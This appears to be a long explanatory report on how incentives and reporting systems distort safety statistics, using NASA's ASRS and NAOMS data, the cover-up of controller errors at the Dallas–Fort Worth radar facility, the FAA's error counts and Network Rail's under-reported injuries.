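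Reporting increased after the compromise. NASA had received about 17,000 reports by 1979 and more than 297,000 by the mid-1990s. That is roughly 17,000 a year in between, up from about 5,000 a year before 1979. The narrower waiver therefore did not prevent a large flow of reports. The FAA never tried Bond's original proposal, so it is unknown whether reporting would have survived it.

### What the counts can show

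NASA claims only that its report counts set a minimum. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes NASA as saying that the database gives "definitive lower-bound estimates" of how often events occur. NASA gives the example of the 34,404 reports it received from 1988 to 1994 of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude, and concludes that at least that many overshoots happened, and probably many more.

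Report counts give a minimum number of events only if reporters are right and nobody counts an event twice. Analysts combine reports of the same event into one record when they recognise them, but NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify or validate reports. The FAA advises that the data should generally not be used to determine trends or distributions, because awareness of the system and motivation to report vary so much across aviation. It recommends using the reports to identify hazards that deserve further study.

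According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the public database. NASA's analysts choose which reports to process fully, so the number of records on a topic depends on their choices as well as on what people report.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. In September 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed to renew the agency's permission to collect reports, estimated the yearly number at about 126,000. Airlines would forward 107,100 of these, or 85%, from their own reporting systems. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how many airlines have arranged to forward them, and a newly connected airline could add thousands without its pilots seeing anything unusual.

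The FAA still funds the system, and the contract for processing reports costs about $3 million a year. In 2025, Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* urged pilots to send the government comments supporting the system. The review that worried him appears to have been the consultation for a routine renewal. The consultation drew 640 comments. NASA describes ASRS as an ongoing programme with no foreseeable end date.

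### When pilots report less

Job insecurity may have an especially strong effect on reporting. Whittingham's *Inconvenient truths* (2022) recounts that reports to safety staff at a regional airline fell tenfold almost overnight while the company was consulting on redundancies. Whittingham headed the UK Flight Safety Committee, but his story is anecdotal and doesn't give the airline's name, the year or the number of reports. If the account is accurate, pilots stopped reporting incidents, because flying could not have become that much safer so quickly.

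Whittingham also writes that reports to some authorities and airlines fell markedly during the pandemic, even after allowing for the reduction in flying. He suggests that pilots were afraid of drawing attention to themselves when jobs were scarce. He again gives no figures and bases his explanation on anecdotes. Reports to NASA fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but that drop alone does not confirm his claim, because far fewer aircraft were flying.

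A fall in reports can be mistaken for an improvement in safety. In the United States, member operators of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) filed 210 voluntary reports with it in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested several possible causes, including the seasons, better safety and lower participation. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) gave lower participation as a more likely explanation because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. But airlines forward most of those, so the total is weak evidence of how willing charter crews were to report.

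The decline did not continue. ACSF's total for the year implies an average of 168 reports a month from July to December, more than in June. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* still called the year's lower volume an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, though it said ACSF would watch for "Reporting Fatigue". By mid-2026, ACSF (2026) was more cautious, writing that the data could direct attention to where risk was concentrated but could not yet quantify how much risk had changed.

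The kind of mistake also seems to affect whether pilots report it. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports that pilots filed with one European airline between 2002 and 2019. After excluding unsuitable reports, it classified the remaining 1,744 by the error or violation that caused the incident. Mistakes in carrying out a task, such as following a procedure incorrectly, accounted for 75%, deliberate violations for 16%, and errors of judgment for just under 9%.

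The researchers suspected that pilots underreported poor operational decisions, because pilots in an earlier survey had said they were unlikely to report them. But the researchers could not estimate how many went unreported, and pilots may simply make fewer errors of judgment. Confidentiality seemed to help pilots report some sensitive subjects. They used the confidential option more often than expected for routine violations, and cited an average of 1.76 underlying factors, such as fatigue or distraction, in confidential reports, compared with 1.22 in the others.

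Safety professionals interviewed in *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) put more weight on what happens after someone files a report. John Goglia, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, said that people stop reporting if they hear nothing back, even when reports are confidential. Antonio Cortés, a human factors consultant, said that believing the company had treated a reporter unfairly could discourage colleagues from reporting, even if the belief was mistaken. These are experienced people's opinions, not measurements, but they fit the pilots' reaction to Bond's proposal in 1979.

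### Duties and protection in European law

European Regulation 376/2014 requires organisations and national authorities to run voluntary reporting systems alongside the mandatory ones. The voluntary systems are for occurrences that mandatory reporting might miss and for anything else a reporter considers a hazard.

The same protections cover both kinds of report. Employers may not use a report to penalise staff who filed it or are mentioned in it. National authorities must not start proceedings over an unintentional violation they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. The limit on proceedings is closer to Bond's proposal than to the 1976 waiver, because an authority that learns of the violation in another way can still act.

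Adding mandatory and voluntary reports together can make an airline look dangerous because its staff trust it enough to report voluntarily. Jurgita Baleviciene, head of safety at the airline Avion Express, told Pierobon that 70 to 75% of its reports were voluntary, while staff at some companies filed only what the law required. If two airlines each had 100 mandatory reports, one with Avion Express's mix would have a total of 333 to 400 reports, and one whose staff filed only mandatory reports would have 100.

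### A survey to measure rates

To measure rates, NASA had to hear from pilots who would never have filed a report. It set up the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) with the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor that also processed ASRS reports. They surveyed more than 29,000 pilots between April 2001 and December 2004, as Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported. Interviewers asked each pilot by telephone how much he or she had flown over a recent period, typically 60 days, and how many times particular events had happened. In its simplest form, the calculation was:

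**estimated event rate = events the pilots recalled ÷ flights or hours they flew**

The survey did not depend on pilots deciding to file reports, and it also measured exposure. A random sample of flights would have been ideal but was not feasible, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). NASA sampled pilots instead, so a flight with more pilots on board had a greater chance of entering the data.

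In 2007 NASA refused an Associated Press request for the survey results, saying the data could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt them commercially. After a hearing in Congress, it released an edited version that grouped answers by year, which hid seasonal and other short-term changes. NASA also worried that the full data might identify pilots. GAO shared this concern in its 2009 review but noted that other agencies had found ways to give researchers access to sensitive data.

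The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the edited data. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data*, a chapter of its report, describes many answers that could hardly be true. Some pilots claimed to have flown as many as 600 hours in 60 days, which is ten hours every day. For several rare events, a handful of pilots supplied much of the total:

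| Event | Total reported | Pilots reporting at least one | Share from the highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing without clearance at an airport with an active control tower | 541 | 161 | 67% from 4 pilots |
| Tail striking the runway on landing | 80 | 24 | 74% from 4 pilots |
| Precautionary engine shutdown in flight | 365 | 215 | 35% from 6 pilots |

One pilot accounted for 303 of the landings without clearance, despite making fewer than 14 flights in the period. Leaving out the four highest answers would cut the estimated rate by about two thirds, and a single answer of that size could create a false trend from one year to the next. Either the pilots gave wrong answers or someone entered them incorrectly. Simple checks during the interviews would have caught many of these errors.

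Pilots also tended to give numbers ending in 0 or 5, as people do when they cannot remember exactly. NASA's invitation letter had suggested keeping logbooks at hand, but the National Research Council found no record of whether pilots used them.

The National Research Council found that the survey's questions combined events from very different parts of aviation, and analysts could not separate the answers afterwards. The general aviation questionnaire, for example, covered private flying together with some charter and scheduled services that official statistics report separately. A change in the mix of flying could therefore alter the overall rate even if the rate for each type of flying stayed the same. A survey avoids the bias that comes from pilots choosing whether to file a report, but its results depend on what pilots remember and how the questions define an event.

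The National Research Council acknowledged that errors would largely cancel out in a trend if they stayed constant, but it doubted that they had. One reason was that the attacks of 11 September 2001 came five months into the survey and might have changed how pilots judged events. NASA's team had found consistent trends in early analyses, but the reviewers could not check these without the full data. The council recommended against using the public data for rates or trends. GAO judged the project's design appropriate and suggested that a new team might analyse the existing data to guide future surveys.

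## Air traffic control errors: hidden at Dallas–Fort Worth, then counted automatically

Air traffic control has radar recordings, which are more reliable than the pilots' memories NASA's survey relied on because they show how close two aircraft came whether or not anyone files a report. For years, however, most FAA facilities checked these recordings mainly when someone suspected a mistake. The Inspector General of the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, twice investigated the radar facility that guides aircraft in and out of Dallas–Fort Worth (DFW). The facility's managers had kept controllers' mistakes out of the count, first by not checking the recordings and later by checking them but entering the wrong result.

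### Whose record an event enters

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Near an airport the usual standard is 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. At cruising altitude it is 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 to 2,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft lose separation when they break both limits at once.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) defines an *operational error* as a controller letting an aircraft get closer than 90% of the minimum distance to another aircraft or an obstacle. (A TRACON, or terminal radar approach control, handles traffic within about 40 miles of an airport.) An *operational deviation* occurs when an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without proper coordination. A *pilot deviation* is a pilot's violation of a federal aviation regulation, whether or not the aircraft keeps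 the required distance. A single event can be both an operational error and a pilot deviation. If managers decide that the aircraft kept the required distance, they record a "non-event".

Facility managers were the first to decide how to label an event. If they declared an operational error, they had to notify headquarters, the facility's total rose by one, and they might have to retrain the controller or remove the controller from radar duty. If they declared a pilot deviation, the file went to a different FAA office, which could take action against the pilot, while a non-event had no consequences for anyone.

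Whether an event was labeled an operational error or a pilot deviation also affected the count of severe events. The FAA graded operational errors from A, the closest encounters, to C, and set national targets for A and B. It did not grade airborne pilot deviations. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) applied the controllers' scale to 478 pilot deviations from fiscal 2007 and estimated that a third belonged in A or B. A manager who blamed a pilot for a controller's error could therefore remove a severe event from the national figures, and a check on the share of severe events would not reveal it.

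### The facility that did not replay its recordings

In March 2004 Anne Whiteman, who worked in air traffic control at the airport, told the US Office of Special Counsel that managers at the radar facility routinely covered up errors. The office, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, referred her complaint to the Secretary of Transportation, who passed it to the Inspector General.

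The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) describes a practice that began in about 1996. When someone suspected an error, a supervisor asked the controllers involved whether they had kept the aircraft apart. If they said yes, the supervisor closed the case. Supervisors could replay the recorded radar and voice data only if a controller admitted that separation was lost or might have been. The facility's manager put this rule into a written order in October 2000.

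The facility declared two operational errors between 1 January and 24 June 2004. On 25 June a new manager, who had just learned of the practice from investigators, ordered staff to replay the recordings for every suspected error. The facility declared 36 operational errors in the rest of the year, 28 of them moderately severe and none highly severe.

If controllers made about as many errors in each half of the year, the facility had previously counted about one for every 18 it counted later. Replaying the recordings of suspected errors probably explains only part of the increase. The investigators replayed 15 incidents from May and June that supervisors had dismissed, and found that five were errors. At that rate, replaying every dismissed case would have added about 15 errors in six months, but the count rose by 34. Staff presumably also reported more suspected errors once a controller's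 denial no longer settled the matter, and while investigators were in the building.

The former manager's motives remain uncertain. One supervisor said the manager had told him that his performance ratings depended on the number of errors. The former manager denied having started the practice, but also attributed it to an agreement with the controllers' union. Investigators could not find the agreement. He admitted destroying a report on a confirmed error. Whiteman blamed an incentive scheme that gave controllers four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. The Inspector General disagreed, because the scheme began only in 2002, granted the time off once and ended after a year.

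FAA headquarters had missed an earlier chance to discover the practice. In 2002 Whiteman reported three incidents through official hotlines, and a headquarters investigator confirmed that two were unreported errors. But he treated them as separate cases and did not find out that the facility was dismissing errors as a matter of policy. Whiteman said her superiors had punished her for speaking out and colleagues had harassed her. The Office of Special Counsel began investigating her claim of reprisal.

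National figures also gave reason for suspicion. In fiscal 2003, the FAA's 20 *en route centres*, which control high-altitude flights between airports, detected errors automatically. They handled about a quarter of air traffic operations and reported 684 errors. The 504 towers and approach facilities, which relied on staff to report errors, handled the other three quarters and reported 501. The centres therefore reported about four times as many errors per operation, a difference the Inspector General found implausible. The wider separation required at high altitude may account for some of it. But pilots, neighbouring facilities and other outsiders first identified 22% of the errors at towers and approach facilities, compared with 4% at centres, so staff near airports were evidently missing errors or not reporting them.

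### Sixty-two misclassified events

In July 2007 the Office of Special Counsel passed on new allegations about the same facility from Whiteman, retired controller Don Craig and a confidential employee. The managers were by then replaying the recordings, as the FAA had told them to. But the Inspector General found that they had misclassified 52 operational errors and 10 operational deviations between November 2005 and July 2007. They had labelled 39 of these 62 events as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifteen of the 52 operational errors belonged in categories A and B.

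Whiteman and the confidential employee had identified 12 suspicious events, and the investigators confirmed all of them. The investigators found the other 50 by examining the facility's files and recordings. Craig said supervisors had ignored five suspected errors. The investigators could not establish that three of these had happened, and found that managers had looked into the other two but misclassified one.

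The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers sometimes used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one that fed the controller's screen. In other cases, they recorded a non-event because the controllers and pilots had coordinated, although recordings showed that they had done so only after the aircraft lost separation.

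The Inspector General concluded that the managers had done this intentionally. Two told investigators they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. FAA regional safety staff had warned managers that some of the events were obviously controllers' errors. From March to July 2007, 8 of the facility's 32 pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other approach facilities.

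The investigators found no specific motive and no sign that senior FAA officials had encouraged the managers. Pay was an unlikely reason, because raises depended on 30 national targets, only one of which concerned operational errors. But the quality assurance manager, who helped decide how to classify events, worked for the facility's managers. They had an interest in a low count and evaluated his performance. In August 2007, while the investigation was under way, the FAA named the facility its region's large TRACON of the year, partly because of its error count. It later rescinded the award, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008).

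#### How the errors got past headquarters

After the first investigation, the FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections. The last took place in June 2005, five months before the first of the misclassified events. Headquarters staff then sampled the facility's radar data remotely, from Washington and Boston, and asked its managers to assess themselves. The managers reported "100% compliance", and nobody checked. Randomly sampling radar data can uncover errors that nobody recorded, but it is a poor way to find errors misclassified as pilot deviations. Finding those required rereading the pilot deviation files, and the headquarters safety office said it had too few investigators to do so adequately.

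The office that investigated pilots could also have caught the errors. But if a pilot's airline took part in a voluntary reporting programme, inspectors accepted the facility's label and forwarded the case to that programme. When the programme's reviewers found the pilot not at fault, they dropped the case without sending it back to the radar facility. A loss of separation could therefore end up in neither the pilots' record nor the controllers'. A routine headquarters audit in March 2007 described the facility's incident reviews as "commendable", four months before the Inspector General's investigation began.

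The FAA's acting administrator accepted every recommendation, according to the Inspector General's summary. The Secretary still told him to report to her regularly, because the FAA had not kept its earlier promises.

#### Looking for the same problem elsewhere

Congress asked whether other facilities were doing the same. The Inspector General's auditors randomly selected 13 facilities and examined 166 pilot deviations that involved a loss of separation, along with 206 other events that facilities had decided were not operational errors. Only three of the 372 were misclassified. The auditors estimated that facilities other than Dallas–Fort Worth had wrongly blamed pilots for between one and seven operational errors in fiscal 2007, and concluded that the problem was not systemic.

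That estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier investigation, which found 14 such events at other approach facilities in four and a half months. But both reviews found a much lower rate of misclassification than at Dallas–Fort Worth.

The audit tested how facilities classified the events they knew about. It couldn't show how many errors went unrecorded at towers and approach facilities, because there was no automatic system to compare with the files. The results of radar checks suggest that facilities were still missing some. Since 2005, towers and approach facilities had been required to check two hours of radar data each month. Facilities reported no errors from these checks in the six months before headquarters tightened its supervision of them. Headquarters then stopped warning facilities before auditing their data, and in the next three months they reported ten errors and three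 smaller losses of separation.

### Automatic detection and reports without penalty

The Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP) gave towers and approach facilities the kind of automatic detection that the centres already had. It raises an alert when recorded positions show two aircraft closer together than the separation standards allow. This makes it much harder for an error to go unnoticed, but staff still have to decide whether each alert was an operational error, a pilot deviation or a non-event. Some alerts are harmless. For example, military aircraft flying in formation can set off the centres' system, and so can pilots who are flying by sight and are themselves responsible for keeping clear.

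By 2010 the FAA had installed TARP at 150 facilities, but used it mostly for the monthly two-hour checks. The agency delayed running it full time, partly because it was likely to detect hundreds of losses of separation that staff would then have to investigate.

The second remedy was the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which the FAA introduced at 322 facilities between 2008 and 2010. Controllers can use it to report their own errors and other hazards in confidence, with some protection from punishment. The FAA modelled it on airline programmes for pilots, and unlike NASA's reporting system, it can lead directly to corrective action within the FAA. According to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013), a committee of three reviews the reports, with one member each from the air traffic organisation, the FAA's safety oversight staff and the controllers' union. AIN also describes complaints that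 the programme analysed its data poorly, briefed facility managers inadequately and often rejected extra training for controllers who had made errors.

A controller who files an ATSAP report has usually met the duty to report the event, but the report does not enter the official count. The programme could therefore lower that count if controllers used it instead of telling a supervisor. An October 2011 GAO report on safety near airports found that 65% of the events reported to ATSAP in 2010 were missing from the FAA's official database. FAA officials replied that these events were probably minor and would not have reached the database before ATSAP either. But 74 of the 253 reports that ATSAP had classified as potentially hazardous by June 2011 were also missing.

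The FAA also removed some of the reasons to hide errors. In July 2009 it stopped recording controllers' names and performance histories in its central database of incidents. A year later it abolished its limits on the number of errors at each facility because officials thought they encouraged supervisors to underreport minor events. In January 2012 it moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices.

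In fiscal 2010 the FAA also introduced a new way of ranking severity. A panel of controllers and a pilot now considers the distance between the aircraft, how fast they were closing, how well the controller and pilots recovered, and how likely the event is to recur. But the panel examines only cases in which the aircraft kept less than 66% of the required separation. Facility officials objected that this limit could exclude aircraft on converging courses that avoided a collision only because of an automatic cockpit warning.

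### The count doubles

Reported operational errors in the air near airports then rose from 220 in January–March 2008 to 378 in the same months of 2011, according to GAO. Because traffic had fallen, the rate rose even more, by 97%, from 9.0 to 17.7 per million operations. It increased by 53% at towers and by 166% at approach facilities.

FAA officials attributed the increase mainly to better reporting, particularly through ATSAP, but its timing better fits the removal of names. In the year after ATSAP began in July 2008, the quarterly rate stayed between 7.7 and 9.1 per million. It jumped to 11.4 in the quarter that began in July 2009, when the FAA stopped recording names, and never returned to its earlier level in GAO's data. ATSAP was still spreading to new facilities at the time, so it may also have helped by persuading controllers that they could safely admit errors.

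FAA officials also suggested to GAO that ATSAP might have increased actual errors, because controllers who felt less accountable might take more risks. They gave no evidence for this, but a safe harbour could in principle affect how often errors happen as well as how likely they are to be reported.

The severity check supports the view that most of the increase came from reporting. Category C errors rose 135%, from 2.8 to 6.6 per million operations, while Categories A and B together rose only about 15%, from 2.6 to 3.0.

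Category A errors alone rose from five in the first quarter to 14 in the last, which looks more worrying, but the first quarter was unusually good. Three months later, the rate was 0.5 per million, not far below the 0.7 of early 2011. Nationwide, including the centres, category A errors rose from 37 in fiscal 2009 to 55 in fiscal 2011. Chance alone would produce a change that large less than one time in ten, so the most dangerous errors may really have increased.

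#### The centres as a comparison group

Error counts from the en route centres can help separate changes in reporting from changes in safety. These centres had detected errors automatically for years, so changes that encouraged controllers to report should have had little effect on their counts. If the counts rose there as well, controllers were probably making more errors.

Errors at the centres rose by 39%, from 353 in fiscal 2009 to 489 in fiscal 2010, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013). The total for all facilities rose by 53%, from 1,234 to 1,887. The Inspector General inferred that part of the national increase was real. GAO had earlier raised the same possibility, based on the centres' error rates.

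Part of the remaining increase, at towers and approach facilities, also came from a change of definition. The Southern California approach facility had a waiver that let aircraft land side by side with less than the normal separation. In 2010 the FAA's safety oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified 147 landings as operational errors. These account for 23% of the national increase, although the aircraft had kept at least the separation the facility thought was required at the time.

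The table compares the centres with the other facilities. The other facilities' totals for 2009 and 2010 are the national figures minus the centres' errors.

| Period and measure | Centres with automatic detection | Towers and approach facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2009 to 2010, number of errors | +39% | +59% |
| The same, without the 147 landings | +39% | +42% |
| Second quarter of fiscal 2008 to second quarter of 2011, errors per operation | +13% | +97% |

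How much of the increase better reporting can explain depends heavily on the period. Between 2009 and 2010, excluding the reclassified landings, recorded errors rose about as fast at facilities that relied on people as at those that relied on machines, so better reporting can explain little of that rise. Over the three years from early 2008, recorded errors rose far more at towers and approach facilities than elsewhere. If the true error rate rose by 13% everywhere, better reporting and changes of definition must have raised the count at those facilities by about 74%.

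The national total was lower in fiscal 2009 than in any of the previous three years, when it ranged from 1,338 to 1,391, so comparisons with 2009 exaggerate the longer-term increase. The three-year comparison avoids that problem but only compares one quarter with another. Given that comparison and the severity grades, the most likely explanation for the doubling near airports is a modest real increase in errors combined with a large increase in reporting.

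The comparison has other weaknesses. Staff at the centres still had to classify each alert, and FAA officials told GAO that centres had begun to ask less often for errors to be reclassified, perhaps because they expected not to be punished under the new system. If so, some of the 39% also came from a change in reporting. Controllers at the centres also handle faster aircraft with wider separation, so their true error rate could have changed differently from the rate near airports. For example, new approach procedures or busier runways could have raised errors near airports without affecting the centres.

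The Inspector General found other reasons for the higher count. Better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings made errors easier to confirm. The FAA had also begun to insist that controllers catch the mistakes pilots made when repeating instructions, and it counted a failure to do so as an operational error. At seven of the ten facilities with the largest increases, managers and controllers attributed the increases to factors other than ATSAP.

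### Runway incursions

Aircraft, vehicles and people also enter runways when they should not. GAO found that these *runway incursions* at airports with control towers rose from 733 in fiscal 2004 to 966 in fiscal 2010, and from 11.4 to 17.8 per million operations. In October 2007, at the start of fiscal 2008, the FAA adopted the international definition, which covers any incorrect presence on the protected area of a runway.

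The new definition accounts for at most about 36% of the increase. The rate had risen from 11.4 to 14.4 by fiscal 2007, before the definition changed. It rose to 16.7 in the first year under the new definition and to 17.8 by 2010. If the definition caused all of that first year's increase, it would account for 2.3 of the 6.4 points. It would account for less if some of that year's increase was real, and for none if the figures for earlier years already followed the new definition.

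Better detection may have added to the count. The FAA had installed a system at 35 major airports that tracks traffic on the ground and warns controllers of possible collisions. GAO found that reported incursions increased at many of these airports after the system began operating. A warning can both prevent a collision and reveal an incursion that the controller would otherwise have missed.

Serious incursions fell from 28 in 2004 to six in 2010, while the total rose by almost a third. We would expect this pattern if warnings were preventing close calls and staff were reporting more minor events. But a team of FAA officials graded the incursions, and the FAA had a target for reducing the serious ones, so the decline is weaker evidence than a fall in collisions would be. GAO's report contains no sign that the team graded dishonestly.

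### A flat year and another doubling

The official number of operational errors barely changed in fiscal 2011, rising from 1,887 to 1,895. But in August 2011, controllers at Charlotte, North Carolina, cleared 157 take-offs and landings on a runway while part of a disabled airliner intruded on its protected area. Facility staff or the FAA first classified these as runway incursions, but senior FAA officials then decided they were non-events. If they had been counted as controllers' errors, the total would have risen by 9% from the previous year. Excluding the 147 Southern California landings from the previous year's total also gives a 9% rise. The count was flat only because the FAA included one large group of disputed events in fiscal 2010 and excluded another in fiscal 2011.

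The count more than doubled in fiscal 2012, from 1,895 to 4,394, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. By then the FAA was using automatic detection at more facilities and had again changed some of its definitions. It again attributed the increase mainly to better reporting, and noted that high-risk events had fallen as a percentage of the total. That drop is poor evidence of greater safety, because the rise in the total would have cut the percentage by 57% even if the number of high-risk events had not changed. AVweb mentions the 39% increase at the centres as a reason for doubt, but that figure is for fiscal 2010 and cannot be used to test the FAA's explanation for 2012.

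The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Incident Reporting Systems*, a study of the FAA's air traffic organisation, notes that better data collection at first caused alarm. The FAA could not fully answer these concerns because it had no reliable earlier count for comparison. The Inspector General reported in 2013 that the FAA still investigated only TARP alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required separation. Sixteen people in the three regional offices had taken over investigations from at least 300 people at individual facilities. The FAA expected the sixteen to receive another 600 to 900 reports a day once they reviewed data from every TARP facility.

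The Inspector General also asked the FAA to add to its official count any loss of separation that controllers had reported only to ATSAP. The FAA objected on legal and technical grounds and said that TARP already captured the vast majority. The Inspector General was not aware of any attempt to match the two sets of records. Matching them would have tested the FAA's claim, and the overlap could have supported a capture-recapture estimate of how many losses both systems had missed.

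Someone also has to analyse automatic records before they can help prevent accidents. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March the National Transportation Safety Board reported that commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 cases they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine, because helicopters regularly flew a route close to the airport, but the 85 were much harder to dismiss. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the FAA could have used these data at any time to recognise the problem.

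## Railway injuries in Britain: reports under targets and bonuses

Someone has to report a track worker's back injury, because no automatic system records it, and then follow the worker's recovery to find out how serious it was. Network Rail, which owns and operates Britain's railway infrastructure, relied on its managers and contractors to do both. In the second half of the 2000s it also judged them by how many injuries they reported.

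In April 2010 the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR) raised concerns that Network Rail was reporting a low number of less serious injuries relative to major ones. After pressure from the Unite union, the company asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) concluded that staff and contractors had probably left several hundred injuries unreported over five years.

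### The three-day rule

The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 1995, known as RIDDOR, required railway companies to tell ORR about deaths and major injuries at work. Major injuries included amputations, most fractures and any injury that put a worker in hospital for more than 24 hours. Companies also had to report a lesser injury if it left the worker unable to do the full range of their usual work for more than three days in a row, not counting the day of the accident.

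The industry called these *lost-time injuries*, though an injury could count even if the worker missed no work. Someone who came back the next morning but could not lift anything for four days had a reportable injury. Rest days and holidays counted towards the total, so a manager might have to ask a worker on leave whether he could have done his job.

Network Rail's accident form asked only whether the worker had lost time and, if so, how many days. The database marked an injury as reportable if the worker had lost more than three days. The database therefore missed people who returned on light duties or recovered during their days off, even if everyone filled in the form honestly. Some managers also wrongly excluded accidents that had aggravated an old back or knee problem. RSSB also found cases in which Network Rail or a contractor had offered injured workers money to return on light duties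 so that nobody would record a lost-time injury.

Network Rail used these reports to calculate an *accident frequency rate*, the number of deaths, major injuries and lost-time injuries in the past 12 months per 100,000 hours worked. It chose this measure partly because the law required the reports, which should have made the data consistent across departments and contractors.

### How the gap came to light

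ORR noticed the problem through a version of the severity check. The ratio of lost-time injuries to major injuries fell from about three to one in early 2005/06 to about one to one by the end of 2009/10. ORR had mentioned the fall in its papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 without asking for any action. Network Rail did not monitor the ratio.

A falling ratio can have an innocent explanation. Network Rail had issued better gloves and banned Stanley knives for stripping cables. Both measures should prevent more cuts than broken legs. Its directors believed such measures explained the falling accident rate.

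But injuries too minor to report to ORR rose from about 14 to about 18 for every major injury, although better gloves should have prevented many of them too. The missing injuries were those just above the reporting threshold.

The strongest evidence of under-reporting came after Network Rail explained the reporting rules to staff and contractors again in mid-2010. Over the next 24 weeks they recorded 801 minor injuries and classified 82 as reportable, compared with 835 and only 32 in the same weeks of the previous year. The increase is far too large to be chance, and gloves do not explain the earlier low figure, because workers still had them in 2010. If the 2010 share had applied a year earlier, about 85 injuries would have been reportable, which suggests that more than 60% of them were missing from the reports. This estimate may be a little high, because managers under scrutiny may have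 reported more of the doubtful cases.

In a 2009 study, eight contracting companies supplied details of 3,316 incidents of all kinds. Only a third were in the industry's database, although most of the others belonged there too.

RSSB carried out 81 interviews and opened a confidential reporting line. Of the 36 people who gave information through the line, 31 believed that injuries were going unreported. People with a complaint were more likely to call, and some line managers had deliberately withheld the notice advertising the line, so these numbers are a poor measure of how common the problem was. The accounts are more useful for explaining why people did not report injuries.

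### Estimating the missing reports

RSSB estimated the number of missing reports from the major injuries:

**missing lost-time injuries = expected ratio × major injuries − lost-time injuries reported**

The review applied this to Maintenance, where most of the injured were Network Rail's own staff, and to Infrastructure Projects, where most worked for contractors. It used an expected ratio of three to one, based on earlier figures, the recovery in 2010 and comparisons with other industries. This gave about 590 missing injuries, compared with 854 reported, so about 41% of the expected total was missing (the review gives 42%). A ratio of 2.7 to one gave about 500 missing injuries, or 37%. For the whole company, the estimate was 27% to 34%.

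The true uncertainty is wider than this. Lowering the ratio from 3 to 2.7 cuts the estimate of missing injuries by nearly 100, so a ratio of 2 would cut it to about 260. Construction firms reported roughly two lost-time injuries per major injury in those years, although they probably underreported too. London Underground's track and signalling staff reported at least five per major injury. We can therefore be much more confident that reports were missing than about how many were.

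Network Rail also re-examined five years of its own files, which raised its total of lost-time injuries by only 76. It explained that many records lacked the necessary detail and that it could not follow up with the people involved so long afterwards. Most of the missing injuries are therefore inferred statistically rather than identified as individual cases.

Higher figures had circulated before the review. SHP's *Network Rail’s accident-reporting system under scrutiny* (2010) cited Unite data indicating that contractors had failed to report about 700 incidents. Railnews' *Network Rail under fire over 'lost' accidents* (2010) mentioned allegations that as many as 2,500 minor injuries were missing from a single year's records. That number may include injuries that did not require a report to ORR.

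### Contractors' fear of losing work

The ratio of lost-time to major injuries fell at different times in the two departments. The figures below include the corrections from Network Rail's re-examination of its files.

| Year | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
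| 24 weeks after the new briefing, 2010/11 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

About 80% of the estimated missing reports were from Infrastructure Projects. Network Rail introduced accident rate targets in 2004 and began using the rate to assess contractors. In 2006 it suspended the contractor Carillion from bidding for new work because of safety concerns that included its accident rate. Some people in the industry believed Carillion had suffered for reporting honestly. The suspension gave other contractors a reason to keep their rates down, but it cannot have started the underreporting, because the ratio was already low in 2005/06.

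A single injury could make a small contractor miss its target. Track renewal companies also shared a bonus pool of up to £1 million, and a worse accident rate could cost one of them perhaps £100,000. The bonus was probably a weaker motive than the fear of losing contracts.

Individual workers had their own reasons not to report accidents. By one estimate, people on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, did as much as 80% of the contract labour. They feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident. Contractors told RSSB that after an accident everyone nearby might have to take a drug and alcohol test and then wait up to ten days for the results without pay. Reporting an injury could therefore cost a worker's colleagues money. Temporary workers were also hard to trace a few days after an accident, so even a conscientious contractor could miss a lost-time injury.

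### League tables in Maintenance

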